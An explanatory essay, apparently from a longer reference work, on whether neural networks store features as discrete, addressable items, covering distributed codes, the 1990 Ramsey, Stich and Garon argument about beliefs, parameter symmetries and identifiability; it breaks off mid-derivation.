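# Whether neural networks represent features of the world as discrete entities with logical relationships

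## What it means to store something as a discrete item

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers adjusted during training, and much less on rules a person wrote. Trained networks translate text, label photographs and answer questions, so information about dogs, capital cities or the user's age must affect their outputs somehow. People disagree about how networks represent that information. One view is that a trained network contains discrete items, one for each thing it tracks, with logical relationships between them, like entries in a database. The other is that it contains only numbers, with every fact spread across all of them. Philosophers and psychologists argued about this in the 1980s, when networks were small and the debate was often really about the human mind. The question now matters to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain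 what a network does from the computations inside it. A researcher who wants to find the part of a chatbot that represents "this user is a child", and change only that part, can succeed only if such a part exists.

### Names, addresses and values

The clearest example of a discrete item is a variable in an ordinary program. Suppose a shop's software stores a customer's age under the name customer_age. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, assigns that name an address in memory, say 4096, and records the pairing in a table. The value 34 is stored at that address. A rule such as "if customer_age is at least 18, show the wine page" becomes an instruction to fetch the number at 4096 and compare it with 18. A clerk can change the 34 to 35 without changing the customer's postcode or order history. The value also stays at its address when nothing is using it.

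### Weights and activations

A network's basic part is the unit, also called a neuron, which holds a single number. To compute that number, the program multiplies each of the unit's inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns anything negative into zero. For two inputs:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

If a unit has weights of 2 and −4 and a constant of 0, inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 4, so its value is 2. With the same weights, inputs of 1 and 1 give −2, and because this is negative, the value is 0. Units come in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The list of numbers that one layer computes for one input to the network is an activation vector.

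Training fixes the weights, including the constants, and they stay the same for every input unless the network is trained further. Activations exist only for the current input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activation vector at each layer. The transformer's components add their outputs to one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The components therefore share one list of numbers, unlike the variables in the shop's program, which each have their own address. The design reserves no slot in that list for any component, though training might in effect produce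 one.

A network can "store" something in its weights or in its activations. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts its networks with computer memory, where fetching an item requires its address. In these networks, an item is a pattern of activity, and part of the pattern is enough to bring back the rest. Given "actor, intelligent, politician", for example, the connections between units complete the description. An inactive pattern does not exist anywhere. The weights make it possible to re-create the pattern, but each weight helps re-create many patterns, so no particular memory has its own place in the network.

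### Looking for variables in a compiled program

Interpretability researchers have nonetheless used the computer program as their model of a neural network. Chris Olah's informal 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the field's work to reverse engineering a compiled program without its source code. In this analogy, the weights correspond to the compiled instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, and the activations to the program's memory. A unit, or some combination of units, corresponds to a variable.

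Compilation usually removes variable names. Someone reverse engineering the shop's software sees an instruction that compares the number at address 4096 with 18, and has to work out that the number is an age. Before that, they have to decide where one variable ends and the next begins, because memory is only a long row of bytes. Olah argues for doing the same with networks because nobody can check a network's behaviour on every image or sentence, just as nobody can run an operating system on every input. A program's instructions are a finite description of its behaviour on all inputs, but a person can understand them only after dividing memory into parts that make sense separately.

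The comparison is useful, but it assumes that a network contains independent pieces, which is the point in dispute. Olah openly makes this assumption in his essay for the sake of argument. The compiled program had variables before the compiler discarded their names, but nobody wrote variables into a trained network. The comparison also fits poorly with where a language model stores what it knows. The shop's program keeps its facts as data in memory, whereas most of what a language model has learned about the world has to last from one input to the next, so it must be in the weights, which Olah compares to instructions.

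### One unit per item, or many

The simplest way for a network to hold discrete items is to give each item its own unit. Hinton and colleagues call this a local representation (others say "localist"). In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. Early modellers often used local codes for a network's inputs and outputs. Marcus (2003), in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, lists models with one unit for each word, letter, or distance along a balance beam.

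Four units, each either on (1) or off (0), are enough to show the difference. The example simplifies one that Olah (2023) takes from the neuroscience literature in *Distributed Representations*, a note with the same title as the 1986 chapter.

| Object | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| red square | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| blue circle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
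| blue square | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |

In the distributed code, the units stand for red, blue, circle and square, in that order. Each object uses two units and each unit serves two objects, as the 1986 definition requires. Colour and shape can still be changed separately. Turning off the unit for red and turning on the unit for blue makes a red circle blue without changing its shape. These four units are a distributed code for coloured shapes but a local code for colours, so whether a code is local or distributed also depends on which items one asks about.

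The local code has no item for red. It has one for red circles and another for red squares, and these have no part in common. A researcher could still read off redness without error, because the values of the first two units sum to 1 for every red object and 0 for every blue one. Olah makes the same point about a larger version of the code, warning that a successful readout doesn't show that the code has an item for what was read.

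Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making sixteen possible objects. A local code needs sixteen units, and a colour-and-shape code needs eight. Four units are enough if we arbitrarily assign each object one of the sixteen possible on-off patterns. That code is also distributed, but no unit in it means "red", and for most colours no weighted sum of the units identifies the colour. Olah calls the colour-and-shape strategy composition and classes the dense code as an extreme case of superposition, the storing of more items than there are dimensions to hold them. In his account, the two strategies compete for the same space, and people have called both of them "distributed". So even if we know that a network's representations are distributed, we know little about whether they have separable parts. Hinton and colleagues saw distributed representations as one way to implement the explicit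 diagrams of concepts and links that psychologists then used, and warned against treating the two as rivals.

Some units in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such units seem to be rare in large language models, where many units respond strongly to several unrelated things. Much of the search for features has therefore moved from single units to directions, which are particular mixtures of units.

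### The property and the feature

Interpretability researchers look for "features", a word they have used both for parts of a network, such as a neuron that detects cars, and for properties of its input, such as the presence of a car in a photograph. Olah uses both senses in one sentence of his 2022 essay, where he offers the easy first answer that a feature is "something like curve detector or car detector neurons" and then explains this as "some meaningful, articulable property of the input".

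Philosophers' standard terms are "content" for what a representation is about and "vehicle" for the internal thing that carries the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends these terms to the field. For a neural network, the content is a property of an input or of the world, such as being about dogs, and the vehicle is a feature, meaning whatever inside the network stands for that property. An earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects passages from two influential interpretability papers in which "feature" switches between these two meanings.

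As of 2026, researchers had not agreed on what "feature" means. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead treats a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word can refer to single neurons, directions or nodes in a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

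A representation need not have the same structure as what it represents. In *The Best Game in Town*, a defence of the hypothesis that thought has a language-like format, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum note that even a very simple network can express "John smokes" with one unit, which has no parts to match the proposition's subject and predicate. Similarly, every dog is an animal, but a network that classifies dogs and animals perfectly need not contain a dog feature and an animal feature with a relation between them that mirrors this fact.

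### Four demands

"Discrete entity with logical relationships" bundles together at least four demands on what is inside a network.

One feature of a discrete item is separability, meaning that it can be added or removed while the rest stays as it is. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People ordinarily talk about beliefs in a way that allows for this, and Ramsey and colleagues call beliefs understood this way "functionally discrete". They grant that separable beliefs can still depend on one another, since nobody could hold Henry's belief without knowing about cars and refrigerators, and gaining one belief often leads to others. Separability can also apply to what is active right now. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues observe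 that one can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and keep every other word, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same part shows both the pink and the square.

An item is addressable if someone can locate it and then read or alter it by itself. This requires more than separability, since an item might be separable without anyone knowing which numbers to change. A local code makes addressing easy because the item's unit serves as what Hinton and colleagues call a "handle", to which one can attach a name. They granted that attaching a name to a distributed pattern seems harder. A system with their kind of memory can also produce the right item from a partial description even if an outsider has no way to locate that item.

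Storing something as a discrete item also requires re-identification, which means being able to tell that an item found in one place is the same item as one found in another. Barez and colleagues include part of this in their definition of a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit" of information. The financial sense of "bank" should be recognisably the same thing in every sentence that uses it. Separable parts do not guarantee this. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that "green apple" and "green pen" could each consist of two separate parts while the "green" in them differed depending on the part next to it. Re-identification also matters between systems. If we compile the shop's program on two machines, customer_age may be stored at address 4096 on one and 8192 on the other, but the compiler's two tables of names show that it is the same variable, whereas training a network produces no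 such table.

If the relationships between items are logical, the items should combine into larger structures through "and", "not" and "is a kind of", and those structures should affect what the system does next. For example, "A or B" and "not A" together imply B, whatever A and B are. A system can apply that rule generally only if something in it represents "or" and "not" separately from the items they apply to. The system must also distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", which requires binding, a record of which item fills which role.

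A system can meet some of these demands and fail others. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat their own list of language-like properties, which overlaps with this one, as "(somewhat) independent axes", though they expect the properties to occur together in minds. The colour-and-shape code in the table is separable and addressable, but it cannot express "not red". It also cannot distinguish a red circle and a blue square shown together from a blue circle and a red square, because both pairs turn on all four units.

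Hinton and colleagues describe a memory that fails at a different point. In their example, the patterns for chimpanzee, gorilla and gibbon share some units that stand for being an ape, and differ in the rest. The network represents "is a kind of" by including the ape units in the larger set for chimpanzee, and stores no rule that chimpanzees are apes. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training adjusts the weights from all the active units, including the shared ones, so its estimate that gorillas like onions also rises. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training corrects the weights from the shared units, and the liking for onions ends up attached to the units peculiar to chimpanzees. The inference about gorillas is sensible and needs no extra machinery. But learning a fact about one animal has changed what the network has stored about another,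 without a separate step that might or might not have happened, as there was with Henry. Patterns with no overlap would prevent this, but the network would then no longer generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas.

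## The argument that networks contain no separate concepts

The case against discrete features combines claims that philosophers made around 1990, when networks were still small. It has four premises:

1. A network represents a property as a discrete entity only if some part or state of the network stands for that property, and a person could address that part or state alone and recognise it when it occurs again.
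2. In a trained network, every weight and every unit serves many items.
3. Networks trained on the same data compute different values for the same input, and they share nothing that marks the property.
4. Logical relationships need constituents that keep their identity from one combination to the next, and networks lack such constituents.

If all four are true, a trained network does not represent properties as discrete entities with logical relationships.

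If premise 2 is right, a researcher who finds a unit that is active for dogs, for example, can't use it to change only how the network handles dogs, because the same unit also helps represent cats, fur and much else. If premise 3 is right, finding the dog feature in one network doesn't help the researcher recognise it in another. If premise 4 is right, the network's representations of "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" share no part that stands for dogs, so nothing in the network can follow a rule about dogs in general.

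Premise 1 accepts a state, such as a pattern over many units, but premise 2 covers only single weights and units. The conclusion therefore follows only if we also assume that items sharing units cannot change or take effect separately. Critics have attacked this assumption more than premise 2.

Premise 4 goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). The philosopher Martin Davies later proposed a strict version, which Egan sets out and criticises in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995). On Davies's view, someone has the concept of a bachelor only if a single internal state stands for it and is used in every inference about bachelors, whether the bachelor is Oscar or Elmer. Paul Smolensky, a leading advocate of neural networks as models of the mind, had already granted that his kind of network doesn't work like this. Its patterns for coffee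 in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have a family resemblance, but no part of them is identical. Davies's condition requires the states to be identical. A looser condition could accept a close resemblance, but its defenders would have to specify how close it must be.

### Beliefs that come and go one at a time

Ramsey and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of the first three premises in the 1990 paper that contains the example of Henry and his car keys. The paper is about the human mind. People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues ask whether anything in a certain kind of neural network could be a belief in the folk-psychological sense.

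On this account, folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", which has three parts. Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can lose one and keep the rest. They are semantically interpretable, meaning that each is a belief that something is the case, and generalisations about people refer to what their beliefs are about. They also cause other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour.

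It follows that a person can draw a conclusion from one belief without using another that would also support it. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. The butler says that he slept at the hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau could infer that the butler is lying from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We ordinarily assume that exactly one of these happened, even if Clouseau has believed for months that the hotel is closed.

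Ramsey and colleagues note that almost all psychological models of memory before neural networks had room for such facts. One was the semantic network, which is a diagram rather than a neural network. Each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Psychologists modelled memory search by letting activation spread along the links. The paper shows one of these diagrams before and after a single proposition is deleted, with everything else unchanged. A psychologist using the model can also check whether a particular search reached, say, the proposition that cats have paws.

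### Networks A and B

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, Network A, to tell ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", from six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". The network had 16 input units, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. It also had 4 hidden units (those between input and output) and 1 output unit. They trained it with backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

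The network has 68 weights, which connect 16 inputs to 4 hidden units and those to 1 output, and 5 constants, one for each hidden and output unit. Together these 73 numbers determine the network's answers to all sixteen sentences. Many of the numbers that help it accept "Dogs have fur" also help it reject "Fish have fleas". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a part in a given answer, though that question did have an answer for Clouseau and for a semantic network.

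They then trained Network B in the same way, on the same sixteen sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". Adding a proposition to a semantic network adds a node and a few links, but Networks A and B differed throughout, and the differences did not correspond to the extra fact in any systematic way.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Network B was trained separately, not made by teaching Network A one more fact. The comparison therefore can't show how learning a single fact changes an existing network, which is what the example of Henry is about. Some of the differences between the networks may have nothing to do with fish or eggs.

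### No projectable features in common

Ramsey and colleagues also use the two networks in a more general argument, which Jerry Fodor suggested to them. It depends on the idea of a projectable predicate. A predicate is projectable if it belongs in law-like generalisations, so that what we learn about some of the things it applies to is a guide to the others. "Is made of copper" is projectable, because if one copper wire conducts electricity, we have reason to expect that the next one will. "Is in my pocket" is not, because finding that one thing in my pocket conducts electricity gives me no reason to expect that the others do.

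Folk psychology treats "believes that dogs have fur" as projectable, and so did older models of memory. For example, a psychologist using a semantic network would assume that people who hear that a policeman arrested a hippie will remember it with a certain probability. The psychologist would treat those who remember it as a natural group, even though they may differ in every other way.

Networks A and B both store the fact that dogs have fur, and so would countless other networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks "have no projectable features in common" that a theory of neural networks could describe. "Features" here means characteristics of any kind. One could only list the networks individually by their weights.

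This is an early form of premise 3, which goes further because it covers networks trained on the same data. The evidence for the earlier claim is also weak. The paper describes no attempt to match the hidden units of one network with those of the other, and the two networks could still share an item even though their raw numbers differ, just as customer_age could be the same variable at different addresses.

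### A conditional claim about stored beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if human memory works like their networks, then beliefs do not exist. They do not argue that memory does work that way. They add that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the same conditional to reject such networks as models of the mind.

The thesis covers only networks that spread information widely over their weights and constants, whose hidden units have no straightforward meaning individually, and whose designers intend them as models of thinking itself rather than of the hardware that carries it out. Premise 2 therefore helps define which networks the paper is about and is not a finding about networks in general. The paper says that in some networks single units or small clusters do stand for particular properties. In a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich again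 limited the claim to "certain sorts of connectionist models", connectionism being the study of the mind through neural networks. To apply the argument to a current language model, someone has to examine that model and show that it meets these conditions.

Even for networks that do belong, concluding that there are no beliefs requires a further judgement about whether to revise the idea of belief or abandon it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* compares light with demons. Physicists revised many ideas about light when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, but they still held that light exists. Demons were abandoned because medicine came to explain strange behaviour by mental disorders, and nothing in that explanation resembled a demon. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would go the way of demons, but they admit that no general rule separates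 the two kinds of case and that the decision is "a judgment call". A similar question arises if a network contains something that meets most of premise 1 but falls slightly short on the rest.

Beliefs also have to meet stricter conditions than the features that interpretability researchers look for. A belief concerns a whole proposition and has to last, so it must be in the weights, whereas a dog feature only has to stand for a property and may exist only in the activations for a text about dogs. A network could store all its facts in weights that nobody can separate and still compute an activation vector in which "about dogs" is a separate item. Even if the 1990 argument succeeds completely against beliefs, it does not rule this out.

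### Objections that the 1990 paper answers

Some early critics thought Networks A and B were too small to matter, and doubted that anyone could train a network to recognise even a few thousand propositions, a doubt that language models have since removed. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their networks did at least generalise. Network A accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though neither sentence was in its training set. The researchers also argued that their thesis was only about what follows if networks are good models of memory, so it would not be refuted if networks turned out to be bad ones.

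A more serious objection is that the network might store propositions discretely in a way that nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the pieces of a sentence across memory, where someone looking at the raw contents could not locate it. Yet a person who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to ruling out such a hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They reply that critics must show that such a code is likely, not merely possible. That was reasonable in 1990, when there was little evidence either way. But it means that the argument depends on nobody having found a discrete code, so later research can strengthen or weaken it.

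Network A might contain separate concepts. In the original sixteen sentences, the attributes of dogs and cats (fur, paws, fleas and legs) all have input codes with at least four 1s, while the attributes of fish (scales, fins and gills) have exactly two. The third input unit is on for fish and off for dogs and cats. A network could therefore get all sixteen sentences right by checking whether the animal is a fish and whether the attribute is a fish attribute, then answering "true" if both are or neither is. This rule also gives Network A's answers about cats' legs and cats' scales. The paper reports no search for either fish property in the hidden units, and the network may have learned some other solution. If it did learn this one, it may well have separate features for being a fish and being a fish attribute, but it has no separate item for "Dogs have fur".

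Several people suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that the network's discrete representations are its activation patterns. For "Dogs have fur", the hidden units of Network A take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each sentence has its own point, which could be its discrete representation. Ramsey and colleagues reply that activation patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with a great many other things, whereas a network has at most one activation pattern at a time. This is a good answer about beliefs, but it doesn't apply to features that stand for a property only while the network is processing an input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism gives an example from NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce English text.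 It had no unit for consonants or for vowels, but it developed a characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for each.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson also suggested identifying the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even when no water is nearby, and Network A is likewise disposed to reach a particular point whenever it receives "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last, but deny that they are discrete. They see no way to say that Clouseau's disposition about the train was active on one occasion while his disposition about the hotel was not, because the same weights produce both.

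Egan points out that this standard is also hard for the rival models to meet. No symbol-based model has enough data structures for everything a person believes, so supporters of these models also explain many standing beliefs as dispositions. They haven't explained how such a belief comes to play a part in thinking.

### Which premise the critics reject

One can resist the argument by accepting the whole description of Network A but denying that it counts against the existence of beliefs. A description of a network that behaves intelligently without identifiable symbols might supplement an account of the mind in terms of beliefs without competing with it. This reply does not dispute premises 2 and 3, but it rejects premise 1 because it denies that the absence of findable symbols settles whether beliefs exist.

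Egan makes the most detailed case against premise 1. She grants that no identifiable part of the network represents any single proposition, but argues that the representation of a proposition could still have effects. Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion requires that a representation be a discrete part to have effects, and they never argue for this. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which molecular geneticists treat as a discrete item with its own effect on the body, though its chemical structure probably has no special importance in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be discrete for folk psychology even if they are spread throughout the network. She adds that children are competent at explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs at about age six, and there is no evidence that they have any view on how a mind stores beliefs.

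She also thinks the example of Henry is overstated. In her version, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone. But he has then also forgotten that he unplugged something, and that nobody can reach him by phone. If these count as different beliefs, people probably don't lose beliefs strictly one at a time either, so it would be unfair to require a network to.

Egan's reply works better for beliefs than for features. Folk psychology may not depend on how the brain works, but an interpretability researcher needs to know which numbers to change, and calling an item discrete at a higher level of description doesn't identify them. Egan holds that adjusting the weights can change what a distributed network represents, but admits that it may not be obvious how to do this for one particular proposition. Researchers later faced this problem when they tried to edit single facts in language models.

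Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, dispute the assumption that representations which share units can't act separately. They interpret Ramsey and colleagues as arguing that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, then every other representation encoded in them must be active too. They offer a small network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as one in which a single distributed representation can be added or deleted.

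A simpler example, with just two units, shows how that can happen. Store item P by adding (1, 1) to the two units' values, and item Q by adding (1, −1). When both items are present, the units hold (2, 0). Each unit serves both items, as premise 2 says. Now suppose a later unit takes half the sum of the two values. For P alone, Q alone and both together, it gets:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+1)=1 \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1)=0 \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(2+0)=1$$

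The later unit responds to P and ignores Q, though both are spread over the same two units. We can also remove P by subtracting (1, 1) from (2, 0), which leaves (1, −1), the pattern for Q.

Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that nothing in their model is both causally discrete and truly distributed. One could say the same of P and Q, since each has its own direction. But whether we call this code distributed matters little to anyone looking for features, because P and Q are separable and addressable even though every unit helps represent both. The example proves only that such codes are possible. Training might not produce them, and there is no interference between P and Q here because there are as many units as items and the items' directions are at right angles.

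Ramsey was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel about projectability, and revised the original paper's claim. This weakens the early support for premise 3. So does the philosopher Nicholas Shea's proposal, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a network's representations depend on how its activation patterns cluster, not on which units are involved or what values they take. If so, two networks could have the same representations even with different numbers of hidden units. Networks A and B learned from different lists of sentences, so comparing them can't show whether this happens when the training data are the same.

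## Why the same training data gives different internal values

Networks trained on the same data do compute different values for the same input, so the first part of premise 3 is true. Training starts from random weights generated from a number called the seed, and runs with different seeds almost never end with the same weights. The second part, that the networks share nothing that marks the property, doesn't follow from the first, because some differences in the values are unrelated to what the networks represent.

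### Swapping and rescaling units

A network with two hidden units can take a number x and compute |x|, the size of x without its sign. One unit computes relu(x), where relu turns negative numbers into zero, and the other computes relu(−x). The network outputs their sum. The table compares this network with two others.

| Network | First unit | Second unit | Output | Hidden values at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
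| Original | relu(x) | relu(−x) | first + second | (3, 0) |
| Swapped | relu(−x) | relu(x) | first + second | (0, 3) |
| Rescaled | relu(2x) | relu(−x) | ½ first + second | (6, 0) |

All three networks compute |x| for every x. The swapped network has the same two units in the other order. In the rescaled network, the first unit's incoming weight is twice as large and its outgoing weight half as large, so the changes cancel. Comparing only the raw numbers would mislead a researcher, since the swapped network's values at x = 3 match the original's at x = −3. But each network has one unit that is active exactly when x is positive.

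A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Two examples are scaling symmetry and permutation symmetry. Permutation symmetry means reordering the units within a hidden layer, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, credits it to work by Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of 4 hidden units, like the one in Ramsey and colleagues' Network A, has 24 equivalent orderings. A layer of 10 has 3,628,800, and the units in each hidden layer of a deep network can be reordered independently.

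The seed determines which of these orderings training produces. If two hidden units started with identical weights, training would adjust them identically and they would remain copies. Programmers therefore give them random starting weights, so chance determines which unit ends up responding to positive x.

### Rotating a layer

Hidden units that only pass on weighted sums, with no relu, allow many more harmless changes. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a page in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebook, gives the general case. Suppose the hidden vector is z = **u**x and the output is y = **v**z, where **u** and **v** are matrices of weights. Take any invertible matrix **r**, and replace **u** with **ru** and **v** with **vr**⁻¹. The output is the same as before:

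$$\mathbf{v}\mathbf{r}^{-1}\mathbf{r}\mathbf{u}x = \mathbf{v}\mathbf{u}x$$

One choice of **r** is a rotation:

$$\mathbf{r} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

This rotation changes a hidden vector from (5, 0) to (3, −4), and the next layer's new weights undo it. A property that affected only the first unit now affects both, but the output is the same.

The same trick fails with relu, which turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). Undoing the rotation then gives (1.8, 2.4) instead of (5, 0). *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that the changes that remain harmless are those that have the same effect whether we make them before or after the nonlinearity. Reordering the units passes this test for any function that acts on each unit separately. Multiplying by a positive number passes it for relu, because relu(2x) = 2 relu(x). Most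 rotations fail because they mix the units' values before relu sets the negative ones to zero.

Some components of a transformer apply a nonlinearity to each hidden unit, which fixes the axes. The residual stream has no such function acting on its separate entries. Components read from it and write to it through weights, so, leaving aside the details of the rescaling step, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights without changing the network's output.

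Shalizi concludes that if networks allow something like rotation, we have good reason not to interpret single units as features. Unit 37 might represent a grandmother's face, but an equivalent network would have no unit that did. This is a good argument against relying on units, but a weaker one against relying on directions. After the rotation above, the first unit's property lies along the direction (0.6, −0.8), and a researcher who knows that direction can still read or change the property.

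### Different features with the same outputs

Two networks can also compute the same function in ways that no relabelling connects. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use the fact that relu(z) equals ½|z| + ½z. Reversing the sign of a unit's incoming weights leaves the first part alone and reverses the second. If the second parts add up to zero across the layer, we can reverse every unit without affecting the output. For example, with two inputs:

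$$\text{relu}(x_1)+\text{relu}(x_2)+\text{relu}(-x_1-x_2)$$
$$=\;\text{relu}(-x_1)+\text{relu}(-x_2)+\text{relu}(x_1+x_2)$$

Each line can be read as a network with three hidden units. For the inputs (3, 1), the first network's hidden values are (3, 1, 0) and the second's are (0, 0, 4), and both output 4. For (1, 3), the first network's hidden values change to (1, 3, 0), but the second's are still (0, 0, 4). Only the first network's hidden layer records which of two positive inputs is larger. For negative inputs, only the second's does. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, but nobody could find a feature in the second network for which positive input is larger, because its hidden layer discards that information.

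Spare units let a network's internal representations vary even more without changing its function. A unit whose outgoing weight is zero can respond to anything without affecting the output. Theiss and colleagues describe each network by a table of how similar its hidden vectors are for every pair of inputs. They prove that, for relu and similar activation functions, the range of tables possible for a fixed function grows with the number of spare units until it reaches limits that are the same for every function. Two networks that compute the same function can have almost unrelated tables. Theiss and colleagues also question some researchers' suggestion that large networks resemble one another because harder tasks have fewer solutions. They argue that networks usually get larger along with their tasks, so the number of ways to carry out a solution need not shrink.

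Third, the networks may compute different functions that agree on the training data. Suppose the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. Network C has the units relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁) and adds them. Network D has the units relu(x₁ + x₂) and relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and subtracts twice the second from the first.

| Switches | Correct output | Hidden values in C | Hidden values in D |
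|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| on, off | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| off, on | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| on, on | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

Network C has one unit for "only the first switch is on" and another for "only the second is on". Network D has one unit that counts how many switches are on and another for "both are on". Both networks get all four cases right, but if each input is 0.5, C outputs 0 and D outputs 1. Training can also produce such differences. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on this task from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that computed different functions. The similarity tables of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other.

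These results support premise 3 better than the swapped and rescaled networks do, because the internal differences are real. But the networks are tiny and the task has only four training examples. A language model's training text rules out far more alternatives, so the next question is how many remain.

### What the data can fix

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) define a class of models that output probabilities as identifiable up to some relation if any two of its models that produce the same probabilities stand in that relation. The relation specifies which differences to ignore, such as the order of the units. The definition also works for other outputs. Two-unit relu networks without constants that compute |x| are identifiable up to reordering and positive rescaling, but the pair of three-unit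 networks shows that the three-unit class is not.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that earlier work often treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training yields the same representation, up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the hidden factors that generated the data. Networks could have statistical identifiability without structural identifiability if they all learned the same wrong factors. Premise 3 is about statistical identifiability.

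The best-known negative results concern unsupervised learning, in which a network receives inputs without labels. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that finding statistically independent quantities isn't enough to recover the real factors behind the data if those factors can combine in arbitrary nonlinear ways.

People's heights and weights illustrate the construction. We can describe each person by their height percentile and by their weight percentile among people of the same height. These two numbers are independent, and together they preserve all the information. But we could also start with weight and then use each person's height percentile among people of the same weight. That gives a different pair of independent numbers, and the data give no reason to prefer either pair.

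*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves a similar result for models that assume independent factors from the start. If size and colour are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new factors that are also independent and follow the same curves. Each new factor mixes size with colour, yet a model built on them can generate exactly the same pictures. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, and the seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method.

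Both results imply that unlabelled data and independence can't determine which factors a trained network will have, so something else must, such as labels or restrictions on the model. The network could still have separate factors.

### Language models with identical predictions

A language model has more to go on, because every text in its training data comes with a next token to predict. To make that prediction, the model computes a final activation vector f(x) for the text x. It also has a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of each token depends on the dot product of the two:

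$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that models of this form are identifiable up to a linear transformation. The argument is short. Pick a reference token y₀ and compare the probability of any other token with it:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

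The right-hand side measures f(x) along one direction. If f(x) has d entries, d such measurements along independent directions fix it completely. Now suppose a second model gives the same probabilities for every text. Its measurements must be equal too. Write the d difference vectors as the columns of a matrix **L** for the first model and **L**′ for the second. Then:

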